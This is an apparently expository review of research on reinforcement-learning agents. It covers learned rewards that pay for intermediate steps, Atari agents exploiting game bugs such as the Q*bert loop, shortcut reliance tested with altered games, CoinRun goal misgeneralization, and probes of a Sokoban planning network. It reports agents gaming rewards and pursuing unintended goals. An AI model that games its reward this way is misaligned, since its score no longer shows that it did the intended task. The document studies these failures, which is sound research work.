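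*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers an explanation for such failures. People who design or judge a reward tend to approve of both the goal and the steps that usually lead to it. A reward network that learns from these people may then reward the agent for the steps as though they were valuable in themselves. The paper argues that even slightly confusing the steps with the goal can lead to very poor results when an agent maximizes the reward.

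A simple calculation shows why a slight confusion is enough. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the route to the key ends with a climb up a ladder. Suppose people compare two clips, and in neither does the agent reach the key. They will reasonably prefer the one in which it gets to the top of the ladder. Suppose the network consequently assigns a reward of 0.02 to every step that the agent spends there, and a reward of 1 to taking the key. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, waiting at the top forever is worth

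0.02 + 0.02γ + 0.02γ² + … = 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2.

Taking the key is worth only 1 unless it soon leads to other rewards, so the agent does better by waiting, even though the network correctly values the key 50 times as highly as a single step on the ladder. Waiting becomes the better choice once the reward per step exceeds 0.01. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Mhammedi and Cohan used for their agents, this threshold is only 0.001. An agent that gives more weight to the distant future is therefore more sensitive to this mistake.

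The network could avoid this problem by rewarding progress instead of position. If the agent gained 0.02 for reaching the top and lost 0.02 for leaving without the key, it would earn nothing by waiting or climbing up and down. However, people who compare clips are not asked to distinguish progress from position, and a clip that starts with the agent at the top contains no climb for them to judge.

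To expose such failures, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game score. A researcher divides recorded play into stretches of equal length, adds up both quantities for each stretch, and draws one point per stretch. If the learned reward is a good substitute for the score, the points lie close to a rising line. With the rewards from the ladder example, three stretches of 1,000 steps might look like this:

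| What the agent does | Learned reward | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Dies before reaching the ladder | 0 | 0 |
| Spends 10 steps at the top, then takes the key | 1.2 | 100 |
| Spends 900 steps at the top | 18 | 0 |

The last stretch would appear as a point far to the right at the bottom of the plot, so the researcher would know which part of the recording to watch. The plot has to include play by the agent that trained on the learned reward, because if it covered only stretches like the first two, the learned reward would appear to follow the score perfectly.

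The method also needs a trustworthy score for comparison. In an Atari game, the researchers can hide the score from the agent and still use it for checking. In a task with no score, they would need people to judge a fresh sample of the finished agent's behaviour. Even in Atari, the plot might not reveal an agent that exploited a bug in the game, because its learned reward and its score could rise together.

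### Separating the agent, the game and the emulator

Researchers can learn a good deal about the cause of a suspicious behaviour by replaying it. To do this, they need a record of the starting state, the emulator's version and settings, every action, and the reward and screen at every frame. With sticky actions, the record must include the actions the emulator carried out, not only those the network chose.

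Replaying the recorded actions in the emulator without the network should produce exactly the same game. If the blinking cubes in Q\*bert appear again, the network is not needed to trigger them, and the cause lies in how the game or the emulator responds to these inputs. If the replay differs, either the emulator has a source of randomness that the researcher has not controlled or the record is faulty, and it would be too early to draw conclusions about the agent.

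The next step is to compare the score on the screen with the rewards that the program reported. When the score passes a million, the screen shows an ordinary return to zero, but the ALE reports a loss of nearly a million points, so the fault is in the code that reads the score. In Q\*bert, by contrast, the agent's points would presumably appear on the screen as well.

A researcher can check whether a bug is in the game or the emulator by playing the same actions on an unrelated emulator or an original console. If the bug occurs there too, it is in the game program. If it does not, the emulator is the most likely cause, but this evidence is weaker because the other machine may start a frame earlier or later and so respond differently to the same inputs. The Q\*bert network failed to trigger its bug in 22 of 30 games even on the emulator it had trained on. A researcher should therefore try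 many starting delays before concluding that a console does not have the bug.

Mhammedi and Cohan present the middle-room loop as a bug in Montezuma's Revenge, but they don't describe testing it on a console or another emulator. Their description of the jump and the key would let others run such a test by hand. The designers must have intended the first room's key to reappear, though, because some levels require it more than once, as Mhammedi and Cohan point out.

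Once researchers know the cause, they can remove it and see what happens to the score. Testing the existing agent on the corrected game shows how much of its score depended on the bug, while training a new agent on that game shows whether the method can do well without it. The results can be very different, because an agent that has spent most of its training in a loop may play badly when the loop no longer earns points, although the same method might learn to play well if trained on the corrected game from the start.

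The cleanest solution is to correct the program itself, as Ecoffet and colleagues did with the score. This is harder with a commercial game whose source code is not available, so researchers often leave the game alone and change what happens around it. The middle-room filter cancels the benefit of the bug during the search, so the search program looks for something else. The treasure-room rule applies only after the agent has played, so it cannot change what the agent learned. A team that rebuilds this work has to copy both rules, including the limit of 30 rewards, or its scores will not be comparable.

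### Whether using a bug is misbehaviour

Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the Q\*bert bug among their contributions, as evidence that their method can achieve unprecedented scores. Mhammedi and Cohan worked to keep a bug from affecting their scores. Both choices are defensible because the two groups were asking different questions.

Krakovna and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is a legitimate way to score when the aim is to compare learning methods. Finding a rare sequence of actions worth a million points is even evidence of good exploration. On this view, any fault lies with the people who chose the score as the objective, as it did in the CoastRunners boat race.

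However, researchers seldom care about Atari points for their own sake. They use the score, and compare it with human scores, to measure whether an agent can plan, react and deal with new situations. A score of 970,000 from the blinking cubes is misleading as evidence of skill at Q\*bert, even if every point is real. The agent never reached the second level, and its score is almost no indication of how well it can play that level.

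Whether the agent still makes progress in the game seems a better criterion for calling a behaviour an exploit than whether the programmers made a mistake. The loop with the enemy in Q\*bert relies only on rules that the designers put there: enemies follow the player, dead enemies earn points, and points earn lives. Yet the agent stops completing levels, and completing them is the purpose of the game. The agent that waits for a key in Montezuma's Revenge also uses an intended rule. It walks back and forth between two rooms, but it does so to finish the level sooner.

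The choice affects comparisons between methods. Mhammedi and Cohan took the scores of competing methods from the original papers, which may not have discarded games in the treasure room. If they did not, the comparison, if anything, understates the new method's lead. A paper that counted such games only for its own method could claim a large improvement that came entirely from the exploit. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the score with and without these games and stating how many there were.

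### What recordings cannot show

A video of an exploit proves that it can happen, but viewers easily overestimate how often it does. Anyone who watched only the published video of the blinking cubes would not guess that the network failed to trigger them in most of its games. Only one of the three networks trained with the older method had an average high enough to suggest the bug. Three networks are too few to estimate how often the method finds it, just as three runs were too few for Rahtz to estimate his success rate.

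The Q\*bert network always chooses the action with the highest output, and the game appears to have been deterministic, since several other networks got exactly the same score in all 30 games. If only the number of idle steps at the start varied, from 0 to 30, there were just 31 possible games, and 30 random draws would include only about 19 of them on average. By playing each of the 31 games once, the researchers could have counted exactly how many trigger the bug with this network and checked whether those starts had something in common.

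A recording also does not explain why a behaviour arose. The Q\*bert agent's jumps looked random to observers. The agent may have learned a specific sequence that triggers the bug, or only to keep moving after the first level, which happens to be enough to trigger it. The score would be the same in both cases. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training could show whether the jumping began before the high scores. If it did, the bug cannot have taught the agent to jump.

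People who describe a video of an agent tend to attribute motives to it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that their agent learned to "commit suicide" and that it "stops showing interest in completing the level". These phrases make the loop easy to picture, but the video would look the same whether the network merely repeats a sequence of actions that scores points or tracks the enemy and times its jump. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change something in the game, such as the enemy's position or point value, and see whether the agent still jumps.

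## Changing the game to find out what an agent relies on

Researchers can also find out which parts of the screen an agent relies on by changing only one thing in the game. If the agent plays much worse after a change that should not matter, it probably depended on whatever changed. However, a neural network can also fail because it was never trained on such a screen, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

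### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the computer moves the left paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle's height is therefore usually close to the ball's, and an agent can position its own paddle by watching either one.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents trained with PPO relied on the opponent. They trained the agents on the normal game for 20 million frames, with three seeds, and tested them in two altered versions. In one, the opponent was invisible but played as usual. In the other, called "lazy enemy", the opponent stood still after returning the ball and moved again only after the agent had hit it back. The ball was visible in both versions, but the agents could no longer reliably catch it. Importance maps, which mark the parts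 of the screen that most influence a network, had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

Without the game's source code, the researchers have to change the console's memory while the game runs. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, a collection of such changes, describe how they made the lazy enemy:

1. They looked for the opponent's height in memory and found it in two cells, numbers 21 and 50. Writing a new value to cell 50 has no effect, because the game overwrites it at the next step. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle.
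2. At every step, their program compares the ball's position with its previous position to see which way it is travelling.
3. While the ball travels towards the agent, the program keeps writing the height at which the opponent last hit the ball into cell 21.
4. When the agent returns the ball, the program stops writing, and the opponent follows the ball again.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 100 and the ball then drops. The game would move the paddle to 102, 104 and so on, but the program resets it to 100 each time. A later version reads the ball's horizontal speed directly from memory, so it doesn't need the comparison in step 2.

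The change should make the game slightly easier. The opponent normally follows the ball across the screen and back, but the lazy one starts to move only after the agent returns the ball, and often from the wrong height.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem in another type of agent, which receives a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between ball and paddle, and chooses its actions with a decision tree. Each input has a name, so a person can find the opponent's position and delete it. Agents trained without it coped with the altered games. An agent can therefore play Pong well from the ball alone, even though the original agents did not learn to do so with PPO.

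### Seventeen games, six algorithms and 128 people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* applied the same kind of test to 17 Atari games. It mostly re-evaluated existing agents. The researchers downloaded those trained with DQN, three of its descendants and IMPALA, and trained only the PPO agents and some of the object-based ones themselves. Each agent played the original game and each variant 30 times, always with sticky actions. The text once gives the number of variants as 30, but the full list contains 32.

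Most of the variants were meant to make the game easier. A variant of Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, stops all the cars. A variant of Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, removes the monkeys and falling coconuts.

To check that the variants really were easier, the researchers recruited people online and assigned each of them to one of 15 games. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for the record, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. A bonus depended on their scores. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers kept 128, or eight to nine per game, after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. (The main text also mentions 134 participants, without explaining the difference.)

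The table gives some of the results, with the score in the original game followed by the score in the variant:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
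| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where a new maze reduced their average score from 997 to 674. The researchers suggest that participants were tired or had become used to one route through the old maze. The researchers still count all 15 variants as simplifications, but the Ms. Pac-Man scores do not support this classification.

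Agents of every type did much worse in most of the variants. IMPALA held up best but still lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. According to the published scores, the exceptions were Asterix, Freeway, Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner. IMPALA's network is larger and more complex than the one most other agents used, so its advantage may not come from the algorithm.

Freeway shows how hard it is to infer the cause from a drop. An agent that has learned to wait for a passing car might wait forever if the cars do not move, which would explain the scores of zero. But another variant stops all the cars at the edge of the screen, and there the results are very different:

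| Agent | Original | Cars stopped at the edge | Cars stopped elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| C51 (a descendant of DQN) | 32 | 34 | 0 |
| PPO | 31 | 39 | 8 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 | 35 |

C51 and PPO scored higher than in the original game when the cars were stationary at the edge, and IMPALA scored higher when they were stationary elsewhere. The cars don't move in either variant, so waiting for traffic can't be the whole explanation. Each network seems to respond differently to the cars' exact positions.

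### Measuring the change

To compare games with different scales, the researchers calculate a performance change. Let S be the average score of an agent or a person and R the score of random play:

change = [(S in variant − R in variant) − (S in original − R in original)] ÷ |S in original − R in original|.

Zero means no change, and −100% means the agent does no better than random in the variant. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The PPO agent scored 38.6 points above random in the original and 5.6 above random with the lazy enemy, so its change is (5.6 − 38.6) ÷ 38.6, or about −85%. IMPALA's is about −10%.

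People's average score rose by only 3 points, from −15.2 to −12.2, and with so few players the difference could be due to chance. This counts as an improvement of about 55% on this measure because they started only 5.4 points above random. After its collapse, the PPO agent scored −15, about the same as people who had practised the normal game. The experiment compares how players respond to a change and provides no evidence that people play Pong better than the agents.

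The measure can also mislead if the variant changes the value of points. In one version of Asterix, people's average rose from 1,358 to 20,384, a change of about +1,500% on this measure. But random play's average also rose, from 219 to 2,062, so points were probably about nine times easier to earn or worth nine times as much. Dividing the variant's scores by this factor reduces the improvement to about 70%.

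Simpler measures have other problems. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents in altered versions of Breakout and divides the change in score by the original score, without subtracting the score from random play. This works in Breakout, where scores start at zero. In Pong, human players' improvement would appear as a 20% drop because their original score was negative. The study's design does make it possible to see when an agent begins to depend on a shortcut, because it used ten agents for each of four algorithms and tested them after every million training steps.

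### Repeating the tests in rewritten games

In October 2026, members of the same group published a follow-up, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). It describes new versions of more than 45 Atari games, written from scratch to run on graphics processors. The researchers trained PPO agents with three seeds on 15 of these games, then tested them in altered versions without further training. Performance again fell in most variants, including simplifications and purely visual changes.

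This is a stronger check than a rerun because both the games and the agents were new. The earlier drops are therefore unlikely to have come only from side effects of writing to the console's memory. The confirmation is not independent, however, because the same group at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran all the HackAtari studies. The agents also trained without sticky actions, so some of the drops may come from memorized sequences of moves.

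Delfosse and colleagues report that agents found the same shortcuts in the new and original versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist, although Bank Heist is not among the 15 games in their main comparison. The rewritten games differ from the originals in small ways, and the researchers do not expect an agent trained on one version to work directly on the other. To find missing rules, they had a language model compare each program with the game's manual, and people then played both versions side by side. In Frostbite, for example, the player builds an igloo and normally loses a block for reversing the direction of an ice floe. The program did not remove a block once the igloo was complete. The manual did not mention this rule, but a check confirmed that the original game follows it too.

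This procedure works for rules that somebody notices. A bug that only a trained agent triggers, such as the blinking cubes in Q\*bert, could easily be missing from a rewritten game. Researchers who want to study such exploits still need the original program.

The rewritten games have advantages for studying shortcuts. Researchers can move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game does not store in memory, or penalize the player for punching. Training on 100 million steps from screen images took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so a team can test many seeds and variants. But Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every variant is a meaningful test, because some change the goal or the best way to play. They recommend reporting results separately for changes to the appearance, the dynamics and the rewards.

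### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, agents can keep nearly all their skill and still do the wrong thing. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed the game to test whether agents can handle unfamiliar levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A program generates each level from a seed, so agents can train on as many as the researchers like. An agent dies if it touches an obstacle on the way to the coin.

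The levels vary in almost everything except the position of the coin, which is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching the coin or the end.

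Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When the coin was in the middle of the level, their agent also ran to the end and typically ignored the coin, so it scored poorly.

In *CoinRun*, the agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, ran past the moved coin when the coin was not on its path. This is consistent with these results, even though the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, because the coin often lay on its way. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often this happens, got the coin in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

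The number of missed coins is a poor measure of how many agents have learned the wrong goal. Suppose an agent never seeks the coin but touches it by accident in 55% of the levels. At most 45% of the levels can count as goal misgeneralization, even though the agent pursues the wrong goal in every level. Researchers can avoid this by placing the coin where an agent heading for the end would not touch it.

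Changing the training levels can correct the goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins, and goal misgeneralization became less likely as the share rose. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

Training can give an agent little incentive to learn the right goal. By a rough calculation, if the coin is in a random place in 10% of the training levels, and an agent that ignores it still touches it in 55% of those, the agent loses only 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5%, of its reward. Adding training levels doesn't help unless the intended and unintended goals earn different rewards in some of them.

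### Unfamiliar input or the wrong goal?

The main objection to these tests is that an agent may fail in a variant only because the screen looks unfamiliar. In Boxing, for example, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when the researchers coloured the player's boxer red. It is more likely that the network no longer recognized the agent's own boxer than that the agent had been pursuing the wrong goal.

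Still, not every visual change makes a network fail. In Breakout, colouring all the blocks red did the PPO agent no harm (its score went from 391 to 413), but colouring the paddle and ball red reduced its score to 4. The size of the visual change can't explain the difference, because the blocks cover far more of the screen, so it matters which objects change. But even a failure like this does not prove that an agent relies on the wrong thing, because an agent should need to see the ball to play Breakout.

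When an agent does worse on a harder variant of a game, it may only lack the skill that variant requires. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* therefore uses simplified variants, on which people do as well as before or better. It argues that an agent that does worse on these variants never learned the task properly.

This reply addresses difficulty but not unfamiliarity. People have seen countless objects change colour or stop moving, whereas the network was trained only on the original game. The participants also had more help than the agents. Before playing, they read a description of the game's objective, which on the sample page for Freeway included the fact that all the cars had stopped. They played the variant last, after practising the original, and had 15 minutes to adjust to it, while the agents' networks could not change during the test.

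A fairer comparison might include an agent trained on the variant. The first *HackAtari* paper provides such scores for PPO:

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variant | Trained and tested on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
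| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, the variant contains everything a PPO agent needs to play well, so the low scores in the middle column come from what the agents learned on the original. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, an agent trained on the variant from the start also scored zero. The variant removes most of the events that earn points early on, and PPO did not find the remaining ones in 10 million frames. The original agent's score of zero in these two games therefore does not show that it relied on a shortcut.

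Kangaroo agents may have learned an unintended aim. In the original game, they concentrate on punching monkeys for points instead of climbing to the joey. Removing the monkeys can't confirm that punching them is the aim, because an agent that has learned to punch monkeys and one that can't find its way will both score zero. A better test would leave the monkeys in place, clear a safe route to the joey and record where the agent goes.

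Another check is to use agents that don't work from ordinary screen images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* includes PPO agents that see each object only as a plain shape on an empty background. These agents scored 96 whether or not the boxer was coloured red, but their score fell to −65 when the researchers switched the positions of the two boxers. Unfamiliar colours can't explain that drop, but the arrangement of the boxers was still new to the agents, so this check rules out only one kind of unfamiliarity.

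With the lazy enemy in Pong, these agents still scored 12, while the ordinary PPO agent scored −15. These agents could also see the opponent, so PPO does not always learn to depend on it. The form of the input seems to influence which cue an agent learns to use.

For the ordinary Pong agents, the evidence for a shortcut is fairly strong but not conclusive. Hiding the opponent removes the cue and freezing it makes the cue misleading, and both ruin the agent's play even though the ball stays in full view. But a final score of −15 could mean either that the agent relies on the opponent or that the change merely confuses the network. Researchers could settle the question by recording where the agent's paddle goes. If the opponent freezes at height 100 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 160, an agent that relies on the opponent should wait near 100, and one that follows the ball should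 be near 160. If the network is merely confused, the paddle's position should have no consistent relation to either height.

Researchers could also reverse the experiment by training an agent only with the lazy enemy and then testing it in the normal game. This agent would have to learn to follow the ball, because the lazy enemy's height is no guide while the ball approaches. In the normal game, it would face an opponent that moves during the approach, which it had never seen in training. If it still played well, unfamiliar movement alone would not explain the collapse of the ordinary agents.

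Even if both experiments confirmed the shortcut, Pong would not be a case of goal misgeneralization. The agent would still be trying to return the ball but relying on the wrong cue, and without that cue it achieves nothing else notable. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, avoids monsters and lava in levels it has never seen and reaches the far wall. Unfamiliar input can't easily explain such competent play, so this behaviour is much better evidence of a wrong goal than any drop in score.

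## Looking inside the networks of reproduced agents

The scores of the Pong agents in the previous section did not show whether the agents relied on the opponent's paddle. Examining a trained network may give more direct evidence. A paper usually offers only scores and perhaps some recordings, but if the weights (the numbers set by training) are released, anyone can feed the network a screen of their choosing, record what each part computes, alter some of those computed values and see whether the action changes. A rebuilt agent also has a network to examine, but it may have learned different things from the original.

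### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are another name for the importance maps mentioned earlier. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch at a time. Suppose the network gives the available actions the scores z₁, z₂ and so on, which it then converts into probabilities, and the scores become z₁′, z₂′ and so on when the patch is blurred. The importance of the patch is

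S = ½[(z₁ − z₁′)² + (z₂ − z₂′)² + …].

If blurring the ball changes the scores for "up", "down" and "stay" from 2, 0 and 1 to 1, 0 and 2, then S = ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 patches on an 80 by 80 pixel screen.

S can be high even when blurring the patch does not affect the agent's choice. If a blur raises all three scores by 1, S is 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

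To test whether the maps can expose a shortcut, the researchers created one. They added pixels at the top of the screen that indicated an expert agent's most likely move, and trained networks to copy the expert. For a control group of networks, the extra pixels were random. Both groups played at or above the human reference level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The difference was clear in the maps, where the extra pixels stood out for the networks that used them. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 11 thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 18 thought so after seeing the maps.

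This shortcut was easy to recognize because it involved a part of the screen away from everything that matters in the game. In Pong, the maps are harder to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the computer opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map marked little except the agent's paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the deterministic game with a precise series of actions. But this network had a memory and the program blurred only the current frame, so an agent that had worked out the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map. Running the agent with sticky actions would have tested their conclusion more directly.

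The maps of the Pong agents that failed without a visible opponent were misleading in a different way. They marked the ball and both paddles, which, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* points out, leads viewers to think that the agent takes all the relevant objects into account. But the maps do not show what the network uses each object for. For example, it might use the opponent's position to set the height of its own paddle and the ball's position to time its moves. Blurring either object would then change the output, and the map could look the same as that of an agent that follows the ball.

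### Testing what the maps suggest

Researchers rarely check such interpretations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested several interpretations of their own agents' maps using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can change any object. In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. One agent's map strongly marked the area around the tunnel, as if the agent were aiming there. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the mark should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the screen. Instead, the mark's strength and pattern changed.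 The agent may still aim at a tunnel where it usually digs one, but the map is not evidence that it can recognize tunnels in general.

In the maze game Amidar, the saliency map marked the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed only this number, for example replacing it with random values. The agent then earned less, usually because it died early, but the mark on the score hardly changed. The agent apparently depended on a number that has no effect on the game, perhaps because in a deterministic game the score indicates how far play has progressed. The map correctly marked the score but did not show how much it mattered to the agent's play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

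The quality of the maps also depends on the method. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four games, testing whether the maps depend on what the network has learned and how faithfully they reflect its decisions. These tests can expose a bad map, but even a faithful map of the Pong agent would not show what the agent uses the ball for.

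### The Sokoban agent that walks in circles

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with a memory to play it. They claimed that the network plans, based partly on the finding that it solved more levels when it had extra time at the start.

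Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, rebuilt this agent and released the new network. Its three layers run three times before each move. They trained it for two billion steps on levels of 10 by 10 squares, each with four boxes. The agent lost 0.1 points per step and gained 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level. The trained network solved 99.3% of the ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a more difficult set.

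Taufeeque and colleagues found the rebuild challenging. The learning curves of their main network matched the original ones, but those of a smaller version did not and were less stable. Their network sizes also differed greatly from those in the 2019 paper, and the original researchers confirmed privately that some of the printed numbers were typos. Taufeeque and colleagues warn against normalizing the advantages, which many PPO programs do by default, so a programmer who started from such a program could have introduced a problem without changing anything.

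Showing the agent the first screen repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chose gave it extra time. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, although a later paper from the same group gives ten steps for this gain. The agent solved some levels only with thinking steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels. In one level, it moved box C first and then blocked the way for box B while pushing box A. With thinking steps, it put A in place first and solved the level.

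### Reading the plan and changing it

To find out what happens during this time, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes, simple formulas that predict something about the game from a network's internal activity. The network holds 192 numbers for each square of the board. From these, the probe predicts whether a box will next leave the square upwards, downwards, to the left, to the right, or not at all. For each of these five answers, it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the answer with the highest sum is the prediction. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on recorded games.

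This probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. But a probe may pick up information that the network holds without using it. The researchers therefore changed the activity and watched what the agent did. If h is the list of numbers at a square and p the list of weights for "up", the sum is h·p. To raise it to a chosen level α with the smallest possible change, they replaced h with

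h′ = h + p × (α − h·p) ÷ (p·p).

For h = (1, 1), p = (3, 4) and α = 30, the weighted sum is 7. Each number in h rises by (30 − 7) ÷ (3² + 4²) = 0.92 times its weight in p, which gives h′ = (3.76, 4.68) and a sum of 30. The sums for the other answers were also set to zero.

The table shows how well four probes predicted, alongside how often changing the network's activity had the intended effect. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases the probe finds. For the last column, the researchers tried several alternatives and counted a success if any of them worked.

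| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intended effect, on average | Intended effect, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was right fairly often, but changing what it read seldom changed the agent's play, so accurate prediction is not enough to show that the network uses the information. The network does use the planned directions of the boxes. Some of the failures in the first row occurred because the network avoided a requested push that would have ruined the level.

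### Why the agent paces

The agent sometimes walks in a cycle without touching a box, even though it incurs a penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that these cycles give the network time to improve its plan. They recorded 13,702 cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

If pacing in cycles gives the agent time to think, it should pace less when it gets that time without moving. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also stopped the agent just before a cycle and gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original route for 30 steps or more. The probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them.

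They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still remained about the same. This is good evidence that training rewards the delay itself. Ignoring discounting, a four-step cycle loses 0.4 points and finishing a level earns 10, so the cycle increases the expected score if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

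Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the pacing "deliberate", but a probe showed little sign that the network represents whether it is in a cycle. The network may simply have learned to move away from the boxes while its plan is poor. About a quarter of the early cycles remained after the thinking steps, and some of these may be accidental.

### Later work on the Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) independently trained similar probes and changed an agent's plans in 200 handmade levels. They also found evidence of planning in a network without a memory and in another game, Mini PacMan, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

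A second paper on the released network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), shows that the probes were unnecessary. It inspects the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

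The weights also show how the network builds a plan. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both plans remained active. The 2024 paper had found no mechanism for choosing between plans and had concluded, with low confidence, that there was none.

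The values in the path channels do not include the step penalty. The agent still tends to prefer short routes, because a short path connects the box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They present the network as an example of a system pursuing a learned objective through internal planning, and describe the difference between that objective and the training reward as harmless. Their main analysis covers a single network, but they found the same mechanisms in four others trained with different seeds.

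### Hex: what an agent represents and what it can do

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined agents that play Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The agents were trained with AlphaZero's method, which combines a network with a search through possible moves. Andy Jones had already released them, including copies saved during training, so the study took only about 24 hours of computing on graphics processors.

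The researchers tested nine patterns that Hex players learn. In a bridge, for example, two pieces both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player connects the pieces by filling the other. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart.

A probe can succeed by learning the pattern itself, even if the network doesn't represent it. As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. The boards still contained the same information, but the patterns no longer meant anything in Hex. If a probe is right 95% of the time on real boards and 70% on rearranged ones, only the difference of 25 percentage points is evidence that the network represents the pattern. By this measure, the network represented most of the patterns well.

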